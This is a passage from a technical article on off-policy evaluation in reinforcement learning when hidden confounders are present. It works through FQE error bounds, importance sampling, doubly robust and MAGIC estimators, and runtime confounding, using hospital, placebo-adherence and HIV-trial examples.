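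Both sets of transition probabilities sum to 1, so their differences sum to zero, and raising the value of every next state by the same amount would not change the error. Wrong transition probabilities at a state therefore bias the estimate only if the possible next states differ in value and the evaluation policy reaches that state. The identity thus gives exceptions to Rawat's statement that the naive estimate is biased whenever the logged transition probabilities differ from the true ones.

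How fast the total error grows depends on how long a wrong transition affects rewards. If the effect fades within a few steps and the policy keeps returning to confounded states, each step adds about the same amount and the total grows linearly. If the effect lasts until the end of the episode, an error at step $t$ can affect all $H-t$ remaining rewards. Summing over steps gives $H(H-1)/2$, so the total can grow roughly with the square of the horizon. This quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely, because with rewards between 0 and 1 no estimate can be wrong by more than $H$. If the policy eventually stops visiting the confounded states, the total levels off.

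The terms can also differ in sign. Clinicians might treat unstable patients less readily in one recorded state and more readily in another, so the errors would partly cancel. As in the one-step case, the errors are less likely to cancel for a policy learned from the same logs.

### Failure with and without recovery

If the reward is 1 for every hour a hospital patient begins without having failed, and failure is permanent, then the true value of treating everyone is $1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots$, with $H$ terms. The logged value is the same sum with 0.92 in place of 0.9.

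At a horizon of three hours, the true value is 2.71 and the logged value is 2.7664. The identity splits the difference of 0.0564 into two terms. At the first decision, the survival probability estimated from the logs is too high by 0.02, and survival is worth 1.92 in later reward, which gives 0.0384. At the second decision, the same error applies to the 90% of patients who are still alive, and survival is worth 1, which gives 0.018.

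The last column of the table changes one assumption, which the paragraphs below explain.

| Horizon | True value | Logged value | Overestimate | Overestimate if patients can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.095 | 4.261 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 6.513 | 7.070 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 8.784 | 10.141 | 1.36 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 12.497 | 2.50 | 2.83 |

When failure is permanent, the overestimate more than triples between 5 and 10 hours, because surviving the first decision leaves more reward to collect and there are more decisions at which to make the error. The growth has stopped by 100 hours because almost every patient has failed by then, and the treatment of patients who have already failed cannot add to the error. The overestimate can never exceed $12.5-10=2.5$ hours, but as a share of the true value it rises from 4% at 5 hours to 25% at 100.

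Now suppose that a failed patient recovers with probability 0.5 each hour and that the logs give this probability correctly. In the long run the patient spends $0.5/(0.5+0.10)=83.3\%$ of the time in the good state, but the estimate from the logs is $0.5/(0.5+0.08)=86.2\%$. The estimate is too high by about 0.029 per hour for as long as treatment continues.

The identity gives the same figure. In the logged process, being in the good state instead of the failed state is worth 1 now, plus $0.92-0.5=0.42$ times the same advantage next hour, and so on, for a total of $1/(1-0.42)=1.72$. The transition error of 0.02 applies in 83.3% of hours, and $0.02 \times 1.72 \times 0.833 = 0.029$.

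Recovery makes the error smaller over short horizons, because a patient wrongly counted as surviving would soon have been back in the good state. Over long horizons it makes the error larger, because there are always patients for whom the next decision matters. At 1,000 hours the overestimate is 28.7 with recovery and still 2.5 without it. With recovery, the average error per hour settles at 0.029, which is also the error in long-run average reward, the measure Kallus and Zhou use to evaluate policies.

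### Two processes with identical records

No estimator can recover the right transition probabilities from the log, however long it is. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two processes that have different transition probabilities but produce the same data.

Each process has two recorded states, one paying 1 and the other 0, along with two actions and a hidden variable that takes the value 1 or 2. The evaluation policy always takes action 1. That action leads to the paying state when the hidden value is 2, and to the other state when it is 1. The processes differ in two ways:

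| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the hidden value is 2 | $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ |
| Probability that the logged decision is action 1, hidden value 2 | $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ |
| Probability that the logged decision is action 1, hidden value 1 | $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ |

In process A the favourable hidden value is more common, but the decision-maker tended to avoid action 1 when it occurred. In process B it is rarer, and the decision-maker tended to choose action 1 when it occurred. The probability of taking action 1 and reaching the rewarded state is $(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)$ in both processes. The overall frequency of action 1 is also the same, so in both logs action 1 leads to the rewarded state exactly half the time. Kausik and colleagues choose the effects of action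 2 so that the rest of the records also match.

The evaluation policy, which ignores the hidden variable, reaches the paying state with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in A and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in B, so its value over $H$ steps differs by $2\varepsilon H$ between them. An estimator receives the same input in both cases and must give the same answer, so it is wrong by at least $\varepsilon H$ in one of them. FQE gives $H/2$, halfway between the two values, so its worst-case error on this pair is the smallest possible.

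At $\varepsilon=0.1$, for instance, the confounding is fairly mild, with $\Gamma$ about 1.6 on Tan's scale. Over 100 steps the policy earns 60 in one process and 40 in the other. Kausik and colleagues also take $\varepsilon=\tfrac12-1/H^2$, where the values differ by almost the entire range from 0 to $H$, but this requires $\Gamma$ of order $H^2$. Without a bound on $\Gamma$, the records may barely narrow the range of possible values for a policy, even though the confounder is drawn afresh at each step.

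### How large the error of FQE can get

Kausik and colleagues also prove that if the confounder is memoryless, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\Gamma=1+\varepsilon$ on Tan's scale, then the error of FQE with unlimited data is at most of order $\varepsilon H^2$ for small $\varepsilon$.

The proof works backwards through the regressions from the last decision. The last regression is correct because the hidden variable does not affect the reward directly. In each earlier regression, confounding can shrink or stretch the estimated value of later steps by a factor of up to $1+\varepsilon$. A reward $k$ steps away passes through $k$ such regressions, so its contribution can be wrong by a factor of about $1+k\varepsilon$. Adding $k\varepsilon$ over the $H$ steps of the episode gives a total error of roughly $\tfrac12\varepsilon H^2$.

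There is a wide gap between this limit and the error of $\varepsilon H$ in the pair of processes, and it has two causes. (The two results also define $\varepsilon$ differently. In the pair, $\Gamma$ is about $1+4\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. This changes the constants but not the rates.)

One cause is that, unusually, the next state in this pair depends only on the current action and hidden value, not on the current state. A wrong transition therefore affects the reward for only one step. In the identity, each step contributes exactly $\varepsilon$, and the errors do not compound.

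The other cause is that the upper limit lets confounding shrink the value of every possible future at once, which cannot happen. If the logs make one next state look less likely than it is, they must make another look more likely, because the probabilities sum to 1. When all the next states are equally good, there is no error. Kausik and colleagues do not show that any process reaches order $\varepsilon H^2$.

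Using this fact tightens the limit. Under the cap, the true and logged probabilities of any next state differ by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$. The error made at one step is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ times the standard deviation of the next state's value. Over an episode, the variances of these values add up to no more than the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2/4$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the standard deviations then add up to at most $\tfrac12H^{3/2}$, so the total error is at most $\tfrac12\varepsilon H^{3/2}$. (To make this exact, one moves from the true probabilities to the logged ones in very small steps and applies the identity to each.)

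Some processes do reach that rate. Suppose a patient's condition score goes up or down by one point each hour with equal probability, but the chance of going up estimated from the logs is too high by an amount of order $\varepsilon$. After $t$ hours, the estimated average score is too high by an amount of order $\varepsilon t$. The score typically moves about $\sqrt H$ points from its start in $H$ hours, so if rewards run from 0 to 1 over that range, each point is worth about $1/\sqrt H$. The reward errors over all $H$ hours then add up to order $\varepsilon H^{3/2}$, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt H$.

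The rates give very different values. At $\Gamma=1.001$ and a horizon of 100, the pair of processes gives an unavoidable error of about 0.025, the variance argument limits the error to 0.5, and the result from Kausik and colleagues limits it to about 5. All three values describe worst cases. The error in a particular problem depends heavily on its dynamics, as shown by the two hospital examples, one with permanent failure and one with recovery.

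### What discounting changes

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the term for step $t$ in the identity is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The total then stays finite however long the process runs, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the horizon $H$. An error that would grow as $\varepsilon H$ becomes order $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the quadratic limit becomes order $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, describe discounting as adding a $1-\gamma$ chance at every step of entering a state where the reward is zero forever. In the hospital with permanent failure, a discount factor of 0.99 in effect lowers the true hourly chance of continuing from 0.90 to 0.891, and the logged chance from 0.92 to 0.9108. The values over an unlimited horizon are then 9.17 and 11.21, so the overestimate is 2.04 instead of 2.5.

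| Discount factor | Overestimate, permanent failure | Overestimate, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 2.04 | 2.83 |
| 0.999 | 2.45 | 28.7 |

Where patients can recover, the error grows about tenfold each time $1-\gamma$ falls tenfold, just as it grew in proportion to the horizon without discounting. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 in this case cuts the overestimate from 2.83 to 0.25, but it also cuts the true value from 83.6 to 8.6, so the relative error only falls from 3.4% to 2.9%. With permanent failure, the relative error falls by about half, from 22% to 10%, but only because the calculation gives little weight to the later hours, when the logged and true survival rates are furthest apart.

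## When the hidden variable persists through the episode

A patient who arrives with undiagnosed heart failure or an unrecorded genetic condition has it at every decision, whereas the shocks in the hospital example passed within the hour. Kausik and colleagues call a variable that keeps one value for the whole episode a global confounder, which is the extreme case of a persistent confounder. The recorded states are then usually no longer Markov, and estimators that agreed in the memoryless case can give very different answers from the same data.

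### What each logged action reveals

Take a hidden value $u$ that stays fixed, and suppose an analyst knows the recorded history up to step $t$, including the latest action. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hidden value:

$$p(u\mid h_t,a_t)\;\propto\;p(u\mid s_1)\;\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi_b(a_k\mid s_k,u)\;\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,u)$$

The product on the right is evidence about frailty from the patient's course. A patient who keeps deteriorating is probably frail, whoever chose the treatment. The product on the left is evidence from the clinicians' choices. If clinicians treat frail patients less often, one treatment is weak evidence that a patient isn't frail, and ten treatments in a row are much stronger evidence. Patients with a long run of the same action are therefore not representative of patients overall.

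Such evidence cannot build up when the confounder is memoryless, so the recorded states stay Markov in that case, but they usually do not when the confounder persists.

The evaluation policy does not take $u$ as an input, so the left-hand product would carry no information about $u$ in data generated by that policy. An estimator that uses the history should therefore keep the evidence from the patient's course and discard the evidence from the clinicians' choices, but the logs contain only the two multiplied together.

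### An example with no states

Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which only the clinicians' choices carry evidence. A hidden variable $U$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone then chooses between action 0 and action 1, $H$ times in a row, and the total reward equals $U$ whatever they choose. The choices are independent once $U$ is known, and the probability of action 1 is

$$p=\frac{\sqrt\Gamma}{1+\sqrt\Gamma}\ \text{ if } U=1,\qquad 1-p=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt\Gamma}\ \text{ if } U=0$$

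At $\Gamma=2$ on Rosenbaum's scale, these probabilities are 0.586 and 0.414, which is a mild preference. Since actions have no effect, the policy "always choose 1" has a true value of 0.5.

Importance sampling gives zero weight to every episode except those with action 1 throughout. If the analyst has correctly estimated the probability of each action given the earlier ones, the weight on the remaining episodes is one over the probability of such a run. The estimate is then the average outcome among them:

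$$\frac{\tfrac12p^H}{\tfrac12p^H+\tfrac12(1-p)^H}=\frac{\Gamma^{H/2}}{1+\Gamma^{H/2}}$$

In a million episodes of ten decisions each, about 2,453 have action 1 at every decision. About 2,379 of those have $U=1$ and 74 have $U=0$, so the estimate is 2,379/2,453, or about 0.970.

The same data contain no states, so an analyst who runs FQE and assumes the Markov property regresses on the current action alone. At the last decision, the average outcome after action 1 is 0.586. The regression target at every earlier decision is that constant, so FQE returns 0.586 however long the episode is.

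| Decisions | Likelihood ratio, $U=1$ to $U=0$, after a run of 1s | History-based importance sampling | FQE ignoring history | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.66 | 0.850 | 0.586 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.970 | 0.586 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.586 | 0.5 |

The same confounding in the same data produces an error that grows with the horizon in importance sampling but only persists in FQE. The difference here comes from how much of the history each estimator uses, not from a general advantage of regression over weighting. FQE with the full list of past actions as its state gives exactly the importance-sampling column, because its last regression compares outcomes after complete runs. An estimator that uses only the last five actions gives 0.850 for any horizon longer than five.

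Importance sampling does even worse if the analyst ignores history when computing the weights. Action 1 makes up half of all logged actions, so every unbroken run of action 1 would get a weight of $2^H$. The estimate is then 1.10 at five decisions and 2.44 at ten, although the outcome cannot exceed 1. The weights also reveal the error, since they average 2.5 at ten decisions instead of 1. Dividing by that average lowers the estimate to 0.970, which is plausible but still too high by 0.47.

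### How fast the error grows

Namkoong and colleagues describe the effect of confounding on the bias as exponential in the number of decisions, but in their example the likelihood ratio, $\Gamma^{H/2}$, grows exponentially and the error in the value does not. The error can't exceed 0.5, because the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and the true value is 0.5. It grows roughly linearly at first, by about $\tfrac18\ln\Gamma$ per decision, and levels off as the estimate approaches 1.

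A smaller $\Gamma$ only delays this. The estimate passes 0.9 after 7 decisions at $\Gamma=2$, after 47 at $\Gamma=1.1$ and after 442 at $\Gamma=1.01$. Confounding that would be negligible in a single decision can therefore dominate the estimate if the policy repeats one action for long enough.

The error depends on the policy as well as the horizon. After $n_1$ choices of action 1 and $n_0$ of action 0, the likelihood ratio is $\Gamma^{(n_1-n_0)/2}$, so the estimate for a schedule that alternates between the two actions is 0.5, the correct value, whenever $H$ is even. For "always choose 0", the estimate at ten decisions is 0.030. The estimates for the two constant policies then differ by 0.94, even though the policies have equal value.

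The levelling off also depends on the outcome arriving only once. Suppose instead $U$ is the reward at every step, so the true value of any policy is $H/2$. Namkoong and colleagues include past rewards in the recorded history, and here the first reward reveals $U$, so nothing relevant is hidden from the second decision on. But the first decision is still confounded, and its error of 0.086 affects every reward, so the total error is $0.086H$.

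If the estimator's history contains actions but not rewards, each further action adds to the skew. The usual method, which weights each reward by the decisions up to that point, gives a total error of 3.3 over ten steps and 8.2 over twenty. The error per step approaches 0.5. The total error eventually grows linearly whether or not the history includes rewards, but including them cuts the growth rate to about a sixth.

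### People who keep taking a placebo

Taking placebo tablets throughout a drug trial is a real example of an action that does nothing, repeated many times. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* discusses an analysis of women taking a placebo, in which those who took less than 80% of their tablets died at 1.56 times the rate of the others and had twice the rate of hip fracture. Another study found fewer motor vehicle and workplace accidents among people who took their placebo consistently. The inert tablets are unlikely to have prevented accidents. Such people presumably differ from others in ways that matter for their health.

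Some of those differences are in the records. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, people who kept taking the placebo also survived better, and sceptics have used this gap to argue that nobody should try to adjust a trial for adherence. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reject that conclusion and estimate survival under continuous adherence with inverse-probability weights. So a gap between adherers and non-adherers does not by itself measure hidden confounding. People can also stop taking their tablets because their health is failing. Their health is then a confounder that changes over the episode, and follow-up visits may record part of it.

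### The same records with a real treatment effect

The logs in the no-state example contain a trace of the hidden variable. Action 1 follows action 1 with probability 0.515, and after ten 1s in a row the probability of another is 0.581. But habit could produce the same pattern. A second hospital with no hidden variable could have exactly the same records if its doctors were slightly inclined to continue what they had been doing and each extra dose itself raised the chance of a good outcome, from 0.586 after one dose to 0.999 after twenty.

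In the second hospital, the history-based estimate of 0.999 is correct and FQE's 0.586 is badly wrong. Nobody can tell from the records which hospital they came from, so the table above does not show that ignoring history is safer.

### When FQE fails without confounding

Kausik and colleagues prove how large the error from ignoring history can be. Their process has two recorded states, which I call good and bad, and a hidden variable that is either intact or broken.

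 It starts intact, and the first time anyone takes action 2 it breaks for good.

- Taking action 1 while the variable is intact always leads to the good state.
- In every other case, the next state is good with probability only $1/H$.
- Each step pays 1 for taking action 1 in the good state, and 0 otherwise.

Every episode starts in the good state. Each logged decision is a fair coin toss, and the evaluation policy always takes action 1. The hidden variable never breaks under that policy, so the patient stays in the good state and the policy's true value is $H$.

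In the logs, only one episode in $2^{t-1}$ is still intact at step $t$. The other episodes reach the good state now and then by luck, and FQE, which uses only the recorded state, averages over both groups. With a horizon of 100, intact episodes make up 44% of those in the good state at step 8, and under 5% at step 12. From then on, the regressions treat the good state as one that patients almost always leave straight away. Kausik and colleagues prove that FQE returns at most $2\log H+9$, even with unlimited data. Working through the regressions exactly gives these values:

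| Horizon | True value | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.9 |

The coin tosses don't depend on the hidden variable, so $\Gamma=1$. The bound of order $\varepsilon H^2$ on FQE's error holds only for memoryless confounders, so it doesn't apply here, where it would be zero. FQE can also overestimate the value. If the reward were 1 for each step in the bad state instead, the true value at a horizon of 100 would be 0 and FQE would return 92. A method that computes a lower bound by widening FQE's estimate according to $\Gamma$ would also report 92, because it adds no width when $\Gamma=1$.

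### Hidden state and confounded action

Here, the assumption that the recorded state summarises the past fails. The actions are not confounded, because the coin tosses satisfy sequential ignorability. In the formula for $p(u\mid h_t,a_t)$, the logged choices add no evidence about $u$, because they do not reflect anything clinicians knew about it.

Importance sampling doesn't use that assumption. It needs correct action probabilities and sequential ignorability, and it has both here. An episode takes action 1 throughout with probability $2^{-H}$, and it then has weight $2^H$ and total reward $H$, so the expected estimate is exactly $H$. But the variance is high, and at a horizon of 100 no realistic dataset would contain such an episode. FQE would also be right in the limit if its state included whether action 2 had already occurred in the episode, which the records show, but it would need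 the same rare episodes.

Usually the missing state is harder to reconstruct. Hu and Wager (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, consider phone apps that prompt people to exercise. A person's mood lasts from one prompt to the next and affects the response, but the app does not measure it. If the app randomises the prompts using only recorded information, there is no confounding, but the recorded data are not Markov. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) simulates a similar case where an unobserved regime affects both rewards and later measurements, and notes that methods fitting an MDP to the observed state would be misspecified.

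Hu and Wager's remedy is to weight each reward by only the last few decisions. This works if the influence of the system's past fades over time. The bias then shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions included, while the variance can grow exponentially. They prove that, in general, no estimator has a better rate under their assumptions. Their proof uses a hidden chain, much like the one above, that advances only while treatment continues and returns to the start after a missed dose. That chain can recover from a missed dose, but the hidden variable in Kausik and colleagues' process, once broken, stays broken, so a short window would still mix intact and broken episodes.

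Many real datasets have both problems, because the doctor knows something lasting and relevant to the decision that isn't recorded. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, construct a small process of this sort with six hidden states and two possible observations. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one choice of reward size, the behaviour policy has a value of about 0.59 and the evaluation policy about 0.12. Importance sampling with history-based probabilities estimates the evaluation policy's value at about 0.62, and so ranks it above the behaviour policy, which is much better.

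Tennenholtz and colleagues also propose that these weights are correct if the total reward can be computed from the recorded observations and actions, but this condition isn't sufficient. They assume in their derivation that the probability of the next observation, given the recorded history, is the same under both policies, and confounding makes these probabilities differ. If $U$ were shown as a final observation in the no-state example, the records would determine the reward completely, but the estimate after twenty 1s would still be 0.999.

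An analyst can recompute an estimate with longer and shorter histories. A large change suggests that the recorded state is inadequate, but it doesn't show which estimate to prefer. If software randomised the actions using only recorded information, the longer history is better when there are enough data to support it. If people chose the actions knowing more than they wrote down, a longer history may correct for a missing state, or it may add more evidence of what they knew, which the analyst would then mistake for an effect of treatment.

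## What doubly robust estimators do over long horizons

In the no-state example, importance sampling and FQE produced very different estimates from the same logs. A doubly robust estimator combines them, using importance weights to correct a regression. Without hidden confounding, and with enough data, it gives the right value if either the behaviour probabilities or the regression is right. This protects only against errors in fitting the logs. When a confounder is hidden, the behaviour probabilities and the regression can both fit the logs perfectly and the estimate can still be wrong.

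### The recursion

One can compute importance sampling with per-step weights by working backwards through each episode. Start with $I_{H+1}=0$ and, for $t=H,\dots,1$, set

$$I_t=\rho_t\,(R_t+\gamma I_{t+1})$$

Jiang and Li noticed that each step then looks like a separate one-decision problem whose outcome is $R_t+\gamma I_{t+1}$. Statisticians already had a doubly robust estimator for one decision, which predicts the outcome under the evaluation policy and then adds the weighted prediction error for the logged action. Jiang and Li apply it at every step. With $D_{H+1}=0$,

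$$D_t=\hat v_t(h_t)+\rho_t\big(R_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat q_t(h_t,A_t)\big),\qquad \hat v_t(h_t)=\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid h_t)\,\hat q_t(h_t,a)$$

The estimate is the average of $D_1$ over all episodes. If $\hat q$ is zero everywhere, this is ordinary importance sampling.

In the HIV trial from the first section, suppose an analyst evaluates "always treat" with the right treatment probabilities but a useless regression that predicts a score of 50 for everyone. For a person treated twice with a high CD4 count, the second step gives $50+2.5\times(76-50)=115$ and the first gives $50+2\times(115-50)=180$.

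| People | First treatment | CD4 count | Second treatment | $D_2$ | $D_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | yes | high | yes | 115 | 180 |
| 6,400 | yes | low | yes | 42.5 | 35 |
| 6,400 | yes | either | no | 50 | 50 |
| 16,000 | no | either | either | not needed | 50 |

The average of the last column is 60, the right answer. Suppose instead that the regression is right but the analyst wrongly believes that a fair coin decided every second treatment. The prediction errors at the second step are all zero, so the wrong weights have no effect and the estimate is again 60.

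The estimate is unbiased only if the analyst fits the regression on different episodes from the ones it corrects. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li split the episodes into parts, correct each part with a regression fitted on the others, and average the results. Statisticians call this cross-fitting.

### What a good regression does to the variance

Write $\Delta_t=\hat q_t-q_t$ for the error of the regression, and let the subscript on a variance or mean stand for "given the states and actions before step $t$". With known behaviour probabilities, Jiang and Li prove that

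$$\operatorname{Var}_t[D_t]=\operatorname{Var}_t[V_t(S_t)]+\mathbb{E}_t\big[\operatorname{Var}_t(\rho_t\Delta_t\mid S_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\operatorname{Var}_{t+1}[R_t]\big]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\operatorname{Var}_{t+1}[D_{t+1}]\big]$$

The four terms come from chance in the state the patient reaches, the logged action, the reward, and everything later. Only the term for the logged action contains $\Delta_t$, so a better regression can remove only that noise at each step. Noise builds up because the last term multiplies the variance from all later steps by $\rho_t^2$. For a reward at step 10, ten squared ratios multiply the noise.

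The regression therefore helps more when the environment is more predictable. Jiang and Li tested the estimator on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, with 100 decisions per episode and 5,000 episodes. It beat importance sampling for all four policies they tried. But Mountain Car is more predictable than patients are. Its dynamics are deterministic, so the state and action determine what happens next, and a good regression can remove almost all the variance that accumulates.

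### Weighted and blended versions

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the same estimator without the recursion. For $n$ episodes, with $\rho_{1:t}$ for the product of the first $t$ ratios, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat v_1(S_1^i)+\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{\rho_{1:t}^i}{n}\Big[R_t^i+\gamma\hat v_{t+1}(S_{t+1}^i)-\hat q_t(S_t^i,A_t^i)\Big]$$

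The bracket measures how much better step $t$ went than the regression predicted. Their weighted doubly robust estimator replaces $\rho_{1:t}^i/n$ with $\rho_{1:t}^i/\sum_j\rho_{1:t}^j$, so that the weights at each step sum to 1. This usually lowers the variance a lot but introduces a bias that disappears as episodes accumulate. With a single episode, the weight is 1 whatever the evaluation policy is, so the estimator estimates the value of the behaviour policy. With more episodes, the estimate moves towards the value of the evaluation policy.

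In simulations, the weighted doubly robust estimator had the lowest mean squared error of the importance-weighted methods. But its error was higher than that of a purely model-based estimate when the fitted model quickly became accurate, because large weights can turn small prediction errors into large variance.

Thomas and Brunskill therefore also blend the two in an estimator they call MAGIC. For several values of $j$, it uses importance weights for the first $j$ steps and the model for the rest. It then averages the resulting estimates, choosing the averaging weights that minimise an estimate of squared bias plus variance. In a simulation where the recorded state was inadequate early in each episode but adequate later, MAGIC was more accurate than both the weighted estimator and the model.

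MAGIC estimates a candidate's bias as its distance from a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. When there are few episodes, the interval is wide, so MAGIC relies mostly on the low-variance model. As the interval narrows, MAGIC moves towards the weighted estimate. This is sensible only if the weighted estimate converges on the right value.

### The bias when both inputs are imperfect

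Let $\hat g_t(a\mid h_t)$ be the estimated behaviour probability and let $B_t(h_t)$ be the bias of $D_t$ for episodes with history $h_t$. Among those episodes, action $a$ occurs with probability $\pi_b$ and gets the ratio $\pi_e/\hat g_t$. The mean of $D_t$ is therefore

$$\sum_a\pi_e\,\hat q_t+\sum_a\pi_b\,\frac{\pi_e}{\hat g_t}\Big(q_t+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[B_{t+1}\mid h_t,a]-\hat q_t\Big)$$

Subtracting the true value, $\sum_a\pi_e\,q_t$, leaves

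$$B_t=\sum_a\pi_e\,\frac{\hat g_t-\pi_b}{\hat g_t}\,(\hat q_t-q_t)\;+\;\gamma\sum_a\pi_b\,\frac{\pi_e}{\hat g_t}\,\mathbb{E}[B_{t+1}\mid h_t,a]$$

The first part is the product of the two errors at this step. The second is the bias from the next step, carried back with the estimated weight. Repeating the substitution up to the last decision gives

$$\text{bias}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\hat\rho_{1:t-1}\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid h_t)\,\frac{\hat g_t-\pi_b}{\hat g_t}\,(\hat q_t-q_t)\Big]$$

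*Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for a problem described below. Each term is zero if either input is correct at that step, and the product of two small errors is much smaller than either. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) uses this property to justify flexible machine-learning methods, which often converge slowly. If each input's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and becomes negligible compared with the sampling error.

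That argument fixes the horizon and lets the number of episodes grow. If the number of episodes is fixed and the horizon grows instead, the bias can become large for three reasons. The sum has more terms, the regression error can grow because there is more future reward to mispredict, and the errors in the behaviour probabilities compound inside $\hat\rho_{1:t-1}$.

To isolate the compounding, suppose the policy always chooses the same action, there is no discounting, and the regression is too high by 0.1 at every step. Suppose also that the estimated probability of the action is always 5% too low, for instance 0.475 instead of 0.5. The average estimated weight then grows by a factor of $1/0.95$ per step, and the sum is $-0.1\,(1/0.95^H-1)$.

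| Horizon | Bias, probabilities 5% too low | Bias, probabilities 5% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| 50 | −1.2 | 0.09 |
| 100 | −16.8 | 0.10 |

Overestimating the probabilities is much less harmful here, because the weights shrink and the estimate moves toward the regression's, which is only wrong by 0.1. The weighted version would remove this bias in large samples, since dividing by the average weight cancels an error that is the same for every episode, but it would not cancel errors that vary between patients.

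Rawat tested the combinations of right and wrong inputs in a simulated home-visiting programme with five levels of family need. Each dataset had 500 episodes of 16 decisions, and no variables were hidden. The figures are averages over 500 datasets.

| Estimator | Regression or model | Behaviour probabilities | Bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | right | right | −0.03 | 0.76 |
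| Doubly robust | wrong | right | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | right | wrong | 0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | wrong | wrong | 1.71 | 7.86 |
| Model-based | right | not used | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Model-based | wrong | not used | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The doubly robust estimator had no detectable bias when only one input was wrong, as the theory predicts. But when only the probabilities were wrong, its typical error was 6.42, nearly as large as when both inputs were wrong. Even with both inputs right, it was less accurate than the model-based estimate from a wrong model. Double robustness protects against bias, but most of the error in this simulation, which had 16 decisions and 500 episodes, was variance.

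### Why hidden confounding defeats it

The bias formula compares the two inputs with $\pi_b(a\mid h_t)$ and $q_t(h_t,a)$, which are averages over episodes with the same recorded history, and neither includes the hidden variable. With unlimited data, an analyst can learn both exactly, and the formula then gives a bias of zero. But this bias is measured relative to the value that the backward regressions would give with unlimited logs, which equals the policy's true value only under sequential ignorability.

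For example, the "always choose 1" policy has a true value of 0.5 with ten decisions and $\Gamma=2$ on Rosenbaum's scale. An analyst can estimate each input from the full history of actions, which fits the logs exactly, or from the current action alone, which does not.

| Behaviour probabilities | Regression | Doubly robust estimate, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| full history | full history | 0.970 |
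| full history | current action only | 0.970 |
| current action only | full history | 0.970 |
| current action only | current action only | 1.55 |

Double robustness holds here, in that one well-fitted input is enough to recover 0.970, but this is the same wrong answer that history-based importance sampling gives. An analyst who starts with two well-fitted inputs and replaces one at a time with a poorly fitted one would see no change in the estimate, and might find this reassuring. With a million episodes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.963 to 0.976. With a hundred million, it would be a tenth as wide and still centred on 0.970. The interval reflects only sampling error, so allowing for confounding requires a different kind of range, such as one based on $\Gamma$.

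MAGIC has the same problem. If its model ignores history, the model's estimate is 0.586. With history-based weights, MAGIC's estimate would start near 0.586 when data are scarce and move towards 0.970 as data accumulate, so more data would make it worse.

Kim and colleagues provide a test in which the right answer is available. They study "runtime confounding", where a variable influenced the logged decisions and is in the logs, but the new policy may not use it. A hospital might record patients' socio-economic circumstances, for example, but forbid a treatment rule from taking them into account. The policy then chooses from a reduced history $h_t^X$, while the clinicians chose from the full history $h_t$, so the correct ratio is

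$$\frac{\pi_e(A_t\mid h_t^X)}{\pi_b(A_t\mid h_t)}$$

A variable that the policy is forbidden to use still belongs in the regression and in the denominator of the importance weight, but not in the numerator. Analysts often delete such columns because the policy can't use them, which turns a recorded confounder into a hidden one, as deleting the CD4 column did in the HIV trial.

In their main simulation, Kim and colleagues generated 8,000 episodes of five decisions each. The policy could use 20 variables but not three others, which were persistent confounders. Each confounder had a correlation of 0.85 from one step to the next, and so about 0.52 between the first decision and the fifth. They compared a doubly robust estimator that used the three confounders with a naive one that omitted them. Each method learned a policy on half of the episodes and evaluated it on the other half, so data reuse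 can't explain a failure. The researchers calculated the true values by running each learned policy in 500,000 simulated episodes.

When the withheld variables did not influence the logged actions, the two methods learned policies of similar value. As that influence grew, the naive method learned worse policies, and its 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The corrected method still learned policies almost as good as those of a comparison method that could use every variable. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with 2,000 and 32,000 episodes and with two and ten decisions.

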